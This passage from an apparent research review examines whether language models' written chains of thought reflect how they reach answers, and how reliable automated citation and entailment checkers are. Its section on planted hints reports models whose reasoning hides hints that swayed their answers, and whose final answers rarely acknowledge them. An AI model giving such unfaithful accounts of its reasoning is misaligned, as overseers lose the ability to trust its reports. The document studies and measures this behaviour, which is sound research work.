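Suppose a model calculates that a bill comes to £48 and then confirms this using a different method. Altering the confirmation might lower the probability of "48" only from 0.97 to 0.96, because the first calculation still supports that answer. But if the first calculation is garbled, the probability might be 0.60 with the original confirmation and 0.10 with the altered one. The score averages the two drops, (0.01 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.255, which is high, whereas the first comparison alone would make the confirmation look useless.

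Zhao, Sun and colleagues count a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, an average shift of at most half a percentage point. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, but Kimi, with about a trillion parameters, had more than Nemotron, with 120 billion. High scores were rare, and when a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 solved problems from AIME, a harder competition, only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3.

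In one example, a model correctly simplified a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checked the result. Altering the check changed the probability of the answer by about six parts in a trillion when the earlier steps were intact, and by even less when they were altered too. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the alterations changed only numbers. "cot x" contains no numbers, so the altered derivation presumably still ended in "cot x", and the model could have copied the answer from there regardless of the check.

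The researchers describe their score as approximate, focused on maths, and liable to miss some causal pathways. For example, it can miss a step's effect on the answer through later steps. A decision to split a shape into two triangles may determine every calculation that follows, but the model cannot yet answer right after making it, so altering the decision hardly changes the probability of the answer at that point. This may be part of the reason later steps score higher on average. A step can also get a low score because the model corrected for the altered number, which it could do only by reading the step.

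Experiments that delete steps give some support for the score. When Zhao, Sun and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's reasoning and asked it to answer again, it kept most of its accuracy. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered its accuracy. This shows that the model can answer without the low-scoring steps once the others exist, but not that it could have written the others without them. The researchers also retrained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened reasoning, which gives better evidence. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its reasoning fell from 732 to 488 tokens (pieces of text). The paper reports this as a 66% cut, but it is a cut of one third, and 66% is roughly the share that remained.

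### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

A reasoning step cannot change the answer if the model has already settled on it. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, measure this by cutting a chain of thought at eleven evenly spaced points, from beginning to end. At each point they make the model answer immediately, several times, and record how often its answer matches the one it gave after the full chain. If the agreement climbs from 10% to 100%, the reasoning probably contributed to the answer. If it starts at 95% and stays there, they call this premature confidence. They compute a rank correlation between agreement and position in the chain, and count a chain as premature if the correlation is below 0.4.

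They then had another model, o3-mini, look for logical flaws in chains written by two 32-billion-parameter models. The table gives the average number of flaws per chain.

| Type of question | Premature | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Legal reasoning (LSAT) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| Multi-step reasoning (MuSR) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

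Gai and colleagues conclude that premature confidence strongly predicts flawed reasoning. This is fair for the common-sense questions, where reasoning chains with premature confidence had 2.8 times as many flaws, and the gap persisted when they looked only at correct answers. On science and multi-step reasoning, however, such chains had only about a tenth more flaws.

The most common flaw Gai and colleagues found was a final answer that contradicts the reasoning before it. Their example is a question that asks which idea James, who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, would *not* like. The model wrote that James would probably favour the option "control model", and it answered "manual". Gai and colleagues treat these as contradictory, but James's liking for "control model" is a reason to reject it. The quoted sentence therefore fits the answer, and the checker may have misread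 the question. One bad example doesn't invalidate the averages, but they all depend on automatic checkers of this kind.

Other studies have measured how much text comes after the answer. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five models produced 41 to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes an easy problem on which DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps, although a judge could recover the answer from the first. The other 85 contained repeated derivations of the same answer and discussion of what "log" meant. On another problem, which took 45 steps, the answer could not be recovered if even the last step was removed. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often move from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer in a single step. Ending the reasoning there shortened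 it by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance.

Difficulty seems to explain much of the variation in how early answers settle. According to *Reasoning Theater* (2026), they settle early on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but less so on the harder GPQA. This makes premature confidence less worrying than the name suggests. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can explain why without the explanation affecting their answer.

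A model may also reach an answer early without settling on it. Researchers can sometimes read the eventual answer from a model's internal activity with a probe, a simple statistical model trained for the purpose. But *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out that the model might not give that answer if it had to stop there, and that later steps could still change it. In the calculations studied there, the answer the model would have given if stopped usually became consistently correct only near the end.

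Changing the decision itself and reading what the model writes next provides more convincing evidence. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did this for models deciding whether to use a tool such as a search engine. They could predict the decision from the model's internal activity, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Altering that activity flipped the decision in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test. The models' reasoning often justified the new decision. In those cases, the researchers' intervention had caused the decision, so any other reasons the model gave were at best incomplete.

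Justifications written for a known answer can also be poor arguments. In *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, models received a question with its correct answer and had to explain why the answer was correct. Their explanations often failed to match the reference reasoning, even on questions the models could answer unaided. They often left out key facts or added irrelevant reasoning.

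### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can also plant a hint in the prompt to influence the answer, then check whether the model's reasoning mentions using it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the positions of correct answers. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their reasoning did not mention it.

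In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested models trained to reason at length by adding six kinds of hint to their prompts. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that reasoning is faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues showed the same year that written reasoning is also frequently unfaithful on ordinary questions without planted hints.

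Young applied the six kinds of hint to 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The 41,832 runs correspond to asking each model each question once without a hint and once with each of the six. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint was a user's suggested answer, the share across models was 53.9%.

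The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Three automatic methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that suggested the user's preferred answer, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.06). Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, and we can't tell how much of the gap between the 2025 and 2026 results is due to better models.

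Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to users. Young infers that the models systematically suppress these acknowledgements. Another explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning on any subject. A keyword search can also count a mention of a hint as an acknowledgement when the model doesn't admit that the hint influenced it. Still, a person who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

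Hint experiments show that the written reasoning omits something that influenced the answer, but they don't show that the facts it does mention had no influence. Suppose a hint points to option B, and the model writes three facts about B and chooses it. The hint alone may have determined the choice, or it may have led the model to consider B, and the facts may then have led it to choose B. To find out, researchers would have to keep the hint and change the facts. If the model still chooses B when the facts plainly count against it, the facts probably didn't affect its choice.

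### Checking each step against its own premises

Logical bearing requires a different check, because a step's validity doesn't determine whether it affects the answer. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model lists the premises of each step, meaning the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. A checker then judges the step using only those premises. The method was designed for maths, but it also works on a version of Charlie's case with the house added.

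1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023.
3. Bob owns a large house.
4. Anyone aged 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies.
5. So Charlie qualifies in 2023.

Suppose the question mentions the house. Then steps 1 and 3 come from the question, and step 4 comes from the rules. Step 2 is drawn from step 1, and step 5 is drawn from steps 1, 2 and 4. If we trace the premises back from the conclusion, we never reach step 3, so the house has no logical bearing on the answer.

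The method also separates new errors from inherited ones. If step 2 read "at most 15", it would be a new error because that number does not follow from the birth year. Step 5 would still follow from its premises, but one of them would be wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues call the problem in step 5 an accumulation error.

GPT-4o correctly identified only 13% of accumulation errors in a set of wrong solutions to school maths problems when it was shown all the earlier steps, but 45% when it was given premises it had selected itself. Its accuracy over all kinds of step on these problems rose from 69% to 80%. However, checkers given selected premises also reject more good steps. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on MATH solutions with correct answers. A missing premise can make a valid step look unfounded, so finding all the premises matters more than avoiding extra ones. The larger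 models found about 90% or more of the premises, but another model, o1-preview, supplied most of the reference labels, and the researchers checked only a tenth by hand.

The method builds on a 2023 finding by Shi and colleagues that language models solved maths problems less accurately when the problems included irrelevant details. Models have since become much better at maths, so that result is mainly of historical interest. In the 2025 experiments, though, most models still found errors more accurately when they did not see irrelevant steps.

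### Translating steps into logic

VeriCoT, a method from Feng and colleagues, uses a language model to translate each reasoning step into formal logic and a program called a solver to check whether the step follows from the earlier statements. If a step neither follows from those statements nor contradicts them, the language model looks for a missing premise in the question, the source document or common sense. A judge model can then assess whether that premise is acceptable.

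Step 1 comes from the question, so VeriCoT accepts it. Step 2 becomes

age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18.

This does not yet follow, because nothing so far connects age to year of birth. The language model supplies a common-sense premise, that for every person x and year y,

age(x, y) ≤ y − birth year(x).

Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, step 2 now follows. Step 4 follows from the rule in the source document, which covers everyone under 21 who lives with a parent. Step 5 follows from steps 1, 2 and 4.

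Feng and colleagues mistakenly say that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if step 2 had given Charlie's age as at most 15. The premise is only that Charlie is at most 18, so Charlie could be 14. VeriCoT should classify the step as ungrounded, meaning that VeriCoT found no premise that supports the step. A contradiction would need a further premise, such as that people are at least y − birth year − 1 years old.

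Step 3 shows a limit of VeriCoT, which tests whether each step follows but not whether the answer depends on it. If the question mentions the house, the statement about it follows from the question, and the chain passes with an irrelevant fact in it. If the question does not mention the house, the statement is ungrounded, and the whole chain fails even though the conclusion does not depend on that statement. VeriCoT could also test for relevance by having the solver list the statements it used to prove the conclusion.

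VeriCoT rejected most real chains, accepting 45.2% on ProofWriter (a set of artificial logic puzzles), 25.3% on biomedical questions and 15.2% on tax law questions. Most failures were ungrounded steps. Accepted chains led to correct answers more often than chains overall on the puzzles (94.1% against 75.8%) and on tax law (87.0% against 80.0%). In biomedicine the difference was smaller (84.3% against 81.4%), so passing the test is only weak evidence there that the answer is right.

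Some failures are due to VeriCoT itself, because the language model can mistranslate a step or miss a premise that exists. A mistranslation can also let a bad step pass, since the solver proves only that the formulas follow from one another. The judge model judged 77 to 81% of the common-sense premises that VeriCoT added to be necessary, so by its assessment about a fifth had no logical bearing on the steps they were meant to support.

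Valid steps can also rest on a false fact. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to work out how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model subtracted correctly but used 1992 as the launch year instead of 1990. The paper's system combines premise links and a logic solver with a search of outside sources for factual claims. It flags a claim for a person to review when the sources conflict or the search finds none.

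### Weak or irrelevant justification

For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labeled 1,183 chains of thought that four models had written about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. They judged 389 of them unfaithful, and 185 of those had correct answers. One of the paper's eight categories of unfaithfulness is "weak or irrelevant justification", for steps with little or no connection to evaluating the possible answers. The paper's percentages do not quite agree with each other, but this category covers roughly 13 to 15% of the unfaithful chains.

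One model was asked about a New Yorker called Bernie who became famous in the mid-1980s for a controversial act. It correctly answered Goetz, but its written reasoning connected the name with a 1987 incident in which a woman bit a man on a subway train. Neither of the people it named was called Goetz, and the real event was a shooting in 1984, so the stated fact gives no reason to believe the answer.

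Shen and colleagues compared eleven ways of detecting unfaithful chains, two of them simple baselines. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful (precision) with the share of unfaithful chains that the method flags (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best detector overall was a strong language model that read the whole chain. It scored 65 to 79 out of 100 on chains by the two weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but only 42 to 71 on chains by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Detectors that removed steps to see whether the answer changed scored 13 to 67, while random guessing scored 10 to 47. These scores combine all eight categories, so the detectors could be better or worse at finding irrelevant justification in particular.

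The comparison also favours judges that read the text. The experts could not observe what happened inside the models, so they labelled chains by visible signs such as gaps and irrelevant facts. A language model reading the same text can use the same signs. A method that removes steps measures whether those steps affect the answer, so its results can differ from the experts' labels without being wrong. Suppose a chain is a flawless argument for an answer that the model copied from the prompt. The experts will probably call it faithful, but the removal test will flag it. The experts' high agreement (kappas of 0.81 to 0.97) shows only that they read the chains in the same way, and they reached it after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they could not resolve.

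### Explanation, confirmation or decoration

Defenders of written reasoning can argue that a step may be honest even if it has no measured effect on the answer. The model may have worked out the answer internally by the route it then describes. Or the step may be a real check that changed nothing because the first calculation was correct, as when an accountant rechecks a sum that was right.

One way to identify a real confirmation is to remove the two routes separately and then together. If the answer stays the same when either route is removed but changes when both are, each was a working backup for the other. The True-Thinking Score's second comparison approximates this test by garbling the earlier steps, though it can miss cases like cot x, where the answer remains readable.

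A check should also be able to overturn a wrong result. Researchers can test this by planting an error in the first calculation, leaving a correct check after it, and seeing which one the model follows. Zhao, Sun and colleagues collected cases in which models repeated the error despite the correct check. They then adjusted the models' internal activity while the models processed the check, which corrected the answer in up to about 51% of these cases. In those cases, the models had the information they needed but had not used it.

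Testing whether an explanation is honest requires changing the question instead of the reasoning. Suppose a model answers yes, and altering the sentence "Charlie was born in 2005" in its reasoning doesn't change that answer. The researcher can change the birth year in the question to 1995 and make the model answer immediately. If it now says no, the birth year did influence the answer, and the written sentence described a real reason even though it had no effect of its own. If the model still says yes, the sentence was probably a rationalisation. This test should use questions that the model can answer without written reasoning, because a wrong answer on a harder question may only mean that the model needed to reason first.

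Experiments that cut the reasoning short also need a comparison. A jump in the model's confidence at one step doesn't show that the model needed that step, because the earlier steps may already contain enough to reach the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested this by cutting each of 73 reasoning chains just before and just after such a jump. The results fit the idea that models could often recover the answer from the text before the jump, and that the text after it was redundant.

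*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* recommends comparing a probe's reading with three things before claiming when a model reached its answer: how strongly the model itself favours the answer at that point, whether it still favours it at later points, and what happens when researchers intervene. If a probe finds "yes" in the first line of Charlie's case but the model would still switch to "no" after reading the rules, the rest of the reasoning could have changed the answer.

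## How reliable automated entailment checkers are

A checker scores how likely a passage is to support a claim, usually from 0 to 1. Software then flags the claim unless the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold catches more unsupported claims but also flags more supported ones. The number of mistakes of each kind therefore depends on the threshold as well as the model.

### From a pair of texts to a verdict

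The simplest way to build a checker is to question a general language model. Rawte, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Document Attribution*, gave models a claim, such as "De Beers owns 40% of the world's diamonds", and a reference text, in this case an encyclopaedia article on diamonds. The models had to answer only yes or no to the question of whether the reference entails the claim. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a natural score is

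score = P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no")).

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This score can be calculated only if the company that runs the model reveals the probabilities. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) has verdicts but no scores for GPT-6 Astra, because its probabilities were not available.

The other way is to train a smaller model for the task. Human labels are expensive, so Yue and colleagues trained their checker, AttrScore, mostly on existing data from related tasks such as fact-checking and textual entailment. They also created artificial errors by swapping the answer in a claim or passage, or by replacing the passage with another.

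Small checkers can process only a limited amount of text at once. One way to handle a longer passage is to slide a window along it, score each stretch separately and keep the highest score. A claim then passes if a single stretch supports it, which can be a mistake when a restriction appears elsewhere in the passage, as in Porter and Jick's letter on addiction.

### Shortcuts in early entailment models

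Early entailment models could often predict the label from the claim alone. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) traced this to how people wrote the training examples. Crowd workers saw a sentence, such as one about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, and wrote one claim that followed from it, one that might be true, and one that was false. They tended to leave details such as gender and number out of claims that followed ("at least three people"), and they often added a purpose to claims that might be true ("to help provide for her family"). They could make a claim false by inserting "not". A simple classifier that never saw the original sentence learned these patterns and predicted many of the labels correctly. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) proposed using this kind of classifier as a baseline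 for other models, because a judgement of entailment should depend on both texts.

Another shortcut, counting shared words, works when the wrong passages are about something else. It can't reliably separate support from contradiction, because "drug X lowered deaths" and "drug X did not lower deaths" have almost all their words in common. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, measured word overlap on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims that people have compared with research abstracts. They divided the number of words that a claim and its passage share by the number of different words in the two together. The average was 0.064 for passages that support the claim and 0.055 for passages that refute it, a gap far too small to tell them apart.

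Larger models do not depend on such crude cues, but they can still ignore the passage. In 2023, Yue and colleagues examined GPT-4's mistakes, some of which seemed to come from relying on what the model had learned in training. About 31% came from overlooking fine details, and 14% from mishandling comparisons such as "equal" and "roughly equal". For example, GPT-4 accepted an average salary of $131,930 when the passage gave $132,147. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) removes evidence to test whether models depend on the passage.

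### Accuracy on current benchmarks

The main public test of checkers, LLM-AggreFact, combines 11 collections of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its measure is balanced accuracy,

balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2,

where recall is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it flags. Flipping a coin would score 50%. The overall result is the plain average over the 11 collections.

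*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the best systems scored about 79.5% by mid-November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson sell one of those systems. About a year earlier, *HalluGuard* (2025) reported 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a general model that anyone can download, so specialised checkers are only about two points ahead of it. Results differ much more between collections than between systems. The leading systems score around 90% on one collection but 59 to 61% on another, ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts. Errors in the human labels may be part of the reason that systems of different designs all level off at the same score, but someone would have to relabel the claims to find out.

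Two checkers with similar average scores can make different mistakes. Do Rosario and Atef gave the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact to GPT-6 Astra and to Jev, a much cheaper model that returns a probability and writes no text. Astra scored 73.8% and Jev 73.3%, but Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while Astra accepted only 28. Jev's overall score was still close to Astra's because it also accepted more of the supported claims. Astra is therefore the better choice for a user who wants to keep unsupported claims out of a report, though the overall scores don't show this. Those scores are also imprecise. The same version of Jev scores 78.7% on the public leaderboard, which uses a different and much larger set of claims.

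More reasoning didn't help Astra much. At a higher setting its score rose only from 73.8% to 74.1%.

Checkers are particularly likely to miss a single wrong detail in a long summary. One part of LLM-AggreFact pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, and 57 of the summaries are unsupported. One of the commercial checkers in Hobbs and Hinson's system caught 21 of these when used alone, while the full system, which checks the parts of a summary separately, caught 33. The errors that only the full system caught were mostly small, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. But splitting claims up also leads the system to reject more claims that are supported. On a collection of Wikipedia citations, it accepted only 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for the single checker. It rejected some fair paraphrases and some claims in which only a trivial detail was missing.

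Hu and colleagues tested 25 checkers and also found that all of them were poor at recognising partial support, and that they did worse when the support was spread over several sources. After further training on the same kind of data, most scored above 90% in every category. Software had generated this data by editing a database of facts and having ChatGPT write them up, so the trained checkers may partly have learned to recognise the edits, as the early models learned the crowd workers' habits. But they also beat existing checkers on a separate dataset, which suggests that they learned something more general.

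Checkers are much more accurate when they give a judgment with high confidence. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, two commercial checkers both rated with high confidence 5,911 of the 29,320 claims as supported, and 98.7% of those claims were. Accepting every claim in the test would have been right 78% of the time. But the checkers' confident agreement covered only a fifth of the claims, and it did not identify any as unsupported.

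Agreement between checkers is weaker evidence when they aren't confident. Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, about three times as many as we would expect if their mistakes were independent. Some of these 66 may be errors in the human labels. For the rest, using the other model as a second check would not have corrected the mistake.

### One set of outputs, several error rates

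In July 2026, Goo and colleagues compared five checkers on the same AI-written citations. The citations came from four open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. Each model answered research questions with the prompts of OpenScholar, with those of PaperQA2 (both published systems for reviewing scientific literature), and with neither. The most lenient checker, a version of AttrScore with 3 billion parameters, marked about 3% of the citations as unsupported. The strictest, a small entailment model called DeBERTa-NLI, marked about 14 to 18%.

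Two systems may therefore be equally good even if one article reports that 3% of the first system's citations are unsupported and another article reports that 18% of the second's are.

The checkers also flagged different citations. Goo and colleagues took 300 cited sentences and compared the verdicts of three checkers, using a measure of how far two checkers agree on what to flag:

agreement on flags = 2 × (flagged by both) / (flagged by the first + flagged by the second).

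Agreement on which citations to flag was between 0.27 and 0.30 for every pair of checkers, compared with 0.90 to 0.96 for accepted citations. The published percentages imply that AttrScore flagged 13 citations, GPT-4o 20 and DeBERTa-NLI 53. AttrScore and GPT-4o had only 5 flags in common, so their agreement was 2 × 5 / (13 + 20) = 0.30.

Some of the disagreement arises because some checkers are stricter than others. DeBERTa-NLI flagged 9 of the 13 citations that AttrScore flagged, and their agreement is low mainly because DeBERTa-NLI also flagged 44 others. Even if it had flagged all 13, their agreement could not have exceeded 0.39. Strictness does not explain the disagreement between AttrScore and GPT-4o, which flagged similar numbers of citations and would have reached 0.79 with perfect overlap. The counts are small, so the 95% interval for that pair is wide, from 0.08 to 0.50, but it excludes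 anything close to full agreement.

Goo and colleagues tested all five checkers on 208 pairs from SciFact, 137 supported and 71 refuted, to find out which were right. The first two columns of numbers in the table give the results, and the last two apply them to an imaginary report with 1,000 citations, 80 of them unsupported.

| Checker | Recall | Specificity | Caught, of 80 unsupported | Wrongly flagged, of 920 supported |
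|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.90 | 0.54 | 43 | 92 |
| OpenScholar's checker | 0.50 | 0.92 | 74 | 460 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 | 74 | 497 |
| RAGAS | 0.30 | 0.96 | 77 | 644 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.25 | 0.97 | 78 | 690 |

In a set of 1,000 citations, 80 of them unsupported, AttrScore would flag 135, about a third of them correctly, and miss 37 unsupported ones. GPT-4o would miss only 6, but a reviewer would have to read 571 flagged citations to find the other 74. Someone who counted every flag as correct would put the share of unsupported citations at 13.5% using AttrScore and 57% using GPT-4o, when the true share is 8%.

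The checkers are more alike than they look in the table. Goo and colleagues also calculated how often each checker scores a randomly chosen supported pair higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI did so 87 to 90% of the time, and none was clearly better than the others. Most of the difference in the table therefore comes from each checker's threshold for counting a pair as supported. Rewording the prompt can also shift that threshold. On a further 802 pairs, AttrScore had a recall of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.48 with one prompt, and a recall of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.72 with another.

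AttrScore may also have had an advantage, because Yue and colleagues included SciFact in its training data. Goo and colleagues describe the 802 pairs as held out, meaning only that they did not use the pairs to choose the prompt.

### Why the SciFact figures do not carry over

The checkers flagged fewer citations in real outputs than their error rates on SciFact predict. GPT-4o's recall of 0.46 on SciFact means that it wrongly flagged 54% of supported citations, and it flagged an even larger share of unsupported ones. At those rates, it would be expected to flag at least 54% of any set of citations, but it flagged only 7% of the 300 real ones. DeBERTa-NLI would be expected to flag at least 75% but flagged 18%, and AttrScore would be expected to flag at least 10% but flagged 4%.

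A standard correction makes the mismatch plain. If u is the true share of unsupported citations, c the share of those that the checker catches, and w the share of supported ones that it wrongly flags, then the share it flags overall is

f = u × c + (1 − u) × w, so that u = (f − w) / (c − w).

In the imaginary report, this calculation recovers the true share from two very different flag rates. AttrScore's flags give (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.54 − 0.10) = 0.08, and GPT-4o's give the same answer after rounding. On the 300 real citations, the same error rates give −13% for AttrScore and −124% for GPT-4o. A share can't be negative, so the error rates must be wrong for these citations.

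GPT-4o must be far more accurate on supported citations than SciFact suggests. If at least 270 of the 300 citations were supported, it accepted at least 250 of those, or 93%. One likely reason is that a model that has just read a passage often paraphrases it closely, which makes the match easier to see than in SciFact, where claims and passages share few words.

This also weakens one of Goo and colleagues' conclusions. They infer from low recall on SciFact that the strict checkers report high rates mostly because they reject good citations. That may be true, but SciFact is a poor guide to these outputs, and the study has no human labels for the 300 citations, so nobody can tell how many of DeBERTa-NLI's 53 flags were mistakes.

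### A guarantee on the catch rate

Goo and colleagues propose setting the threshold so that the checker catches a chosen share of unsupported citations, however accurate it is. Their method, conformal calibration, needs n citations that people have already judged unsupported. For a target share of 1 − α, the method has three steps.

1. Score the n unsupported citations with the checker and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
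2. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and use the k-th smallest score as the threshold.
3. Flag every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose there are 25 labelled citations and the target is 90%. Then (25 + 1) × 0.9 = 23.4, which rounds up to 24, so the threshold is the 24th smallest score.

If a new unsupported citation comes from the same source as the 25, its score is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the combined order. In 24 of those places it falls at or below the threshold, so the chance of catching it is 24/26, or about 92%. Tied scores can only raise this chance. In general the chance is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k was rounded up.

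The proof's only assumption about the checker is that it treats old and new citations alike. A more obvious method is to pick the threshold that catches about 90% of the 25 labelled citations, for example the 22nd smallest score. That catches only 22/26, or 85%, of new ones. When Goo and colleagues simulated both methods with 25 scores, the conformal threshold caught 92% and the more obvious one caught 85%. With 200 scores, the two caught almost the same percentage.

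The guarantee has limits even when its assumption holds. It is an average over all the sets of 25 citations that someone might have collected, and a particular set can be unlucky. The threshold falls short of 90% whenever at least 24 of the 25 scores happen to lie in the lowest 90% of the distribution, and the probability of this is

25 × 0.9²⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.27.

About one in four users who calibrate on 25 citations will get a threshold that catches fewer than 90% of unsupported citations. The method also doesn't limit how many citations are wrongly flagged. If the checker's scores were random, the method would still meet its guarantee by flagging about 90% of all citations.

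### Why the guarantee failed on harder cases

The proof assumes that the new unsupported citations resemble the ones used for calibration. Goo and colleagues tested what happens when they don't.

AttrScore was calibrated on QASA, a set of questions about research papers. Each unsupported example paired a claim with another passage from the same paper. Such a passage is often easy to reject. For example, a paragraph about how researchers recruited patients doesn't support the claim that drug X lowers deaths. AttrScore gave the unsupported pairs an average score of 0.20, and a threshold of 0.42 rejected 90% of them.

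At the same threshold, AttrScore caught only 37% of the 71 refuted pairs from SciFact, in which the passage directly addresses the claim but contradicts it, as if the cited trial had found no fall in deaths. Its average score for these pairs was 0.50, so most were above the threshold. A stricter threshold, meant to catch 94%, caught only 44%, and one meant to catch 98% caught 61%.

Setting the threshold on the SciFact pairs themselves restores the 90% catch rate, but it raises the threshold to 0.83. AttrScore then flags about 46% of all citations in real outputs, compared with about 3% of OpenScholar's and 6% of PaperQA2's at the original threshold. A reviewer would have to read nearly half the citations, which removes most of the benefit of a checker.

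Refuted claims are close to the worst case, and most real citation errors probably lie somewhere between the two sets. It is therefore sensible to calibrate the checker on errors from the system it will be used to check. Goo and colleagues recommend labeling at least 200 of that system's flagged citations. Taken literally, this would bring the problem back. Flagged citations are the ones with low scores, so the sample would leave out the unsupported citations that the checker had missed, and the threshold would be too low. The labels should come from a random sample instead, but this requires many more of them. If 8% of citations are unsupported, finding 200 unsupported citations takes about 2,500 labels, and finding 25 takes over 300.

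### What a pass does not cover

Goo and colleagues also applied AttrScore to 843 items from PubMedQA, a collection of medical studies labeled by whether each study's conclusion was yes or no. The checker's verdicts agreed with these labels only about as often as expected by chance (a kappa of 0.02). The researchers present this as the intended result, because the checker should judge whether the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true.

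The distinction is right, but this is weak evidence for it because "no" does not mean "incorrect". A study can support the claim that drug X does not lower deaths just as well as another supports the claim that it does, so even a perfect judge of correctness could score near zero here. A better test would pair claims with passages that entail them but are known to be false.

### What happens when the checker sees only part of the passage

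A checker can also go wrong because of the software around it. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two systems that answered questions about 24 research papers. One retrieved passages from the papers, and the other consulted a wiki that a language model had compiled from them beforehand. A second model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each cited text supported its claim. In the May 2026 version, the wiki looked far better, with 40.2% of its cited claims supported, against 18.9% for the retrieval system.

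The software had given GPT-5.4 only the first 1,500 characters of each cited text. Retrieved passages were about 2,500 characters long and wiki excerpts about 430, so the limit affected 128 of the retrieval system's 132 cited claims and none of the wiki's 241. In September, Cochran repeated the scoring with full passages. The verdict changed for 57 of the 132 claims, and the share that were supported rose to 53.8%. The wiki's share was now 41.5%, so the retrieval system scored higher, reversing the earlier result.

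A model's verdicts vary a little from run to run, so Cochran also repeated the scoring with the cut still in place. This changed only 19 verdicts and moved the supported share to 22.7%. Random variation therefore can't explain the reversal.

The mistake came to light because Cochran had people check the results. Two annotators labelled 100 of the cited claims and agreed with each other on 94 about whether the claim was supported. GPT-5.4 had originally agreed with one annotator on only 54 and with the other on only 50. Both annotators accepted 14 claims that GPT-5.4 had judged completely unsupported, and in 13 of these, some of the claim's key terms appeared only after the 1,500th character. Repeating the original test would not have revealed the mistake, because the errors were fairly consistent from run to run.

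With full passages, agreement rose to 69% and 65%, still below the 70% minimum Cochran had set in advance. In all the remaining disagreements, the annotators had accepted a claim that GPT-5.4 judged only partly supported or, in a few cases, contradicted. The annotators had received the same definitions, including an instruction to be strict, but applied them more generously.

### Comparing checkers with people

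In other comparisons with human labels, agreement ranges from excellent to poor, and seems to depend more on the task than on the model. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), each clinical claim came with a short word-for-word quotation, so the checker had little text to search and little room for error. On 70 claim-quotation pairs, it agreed with two annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81, compared with 0.85 between the annotators).

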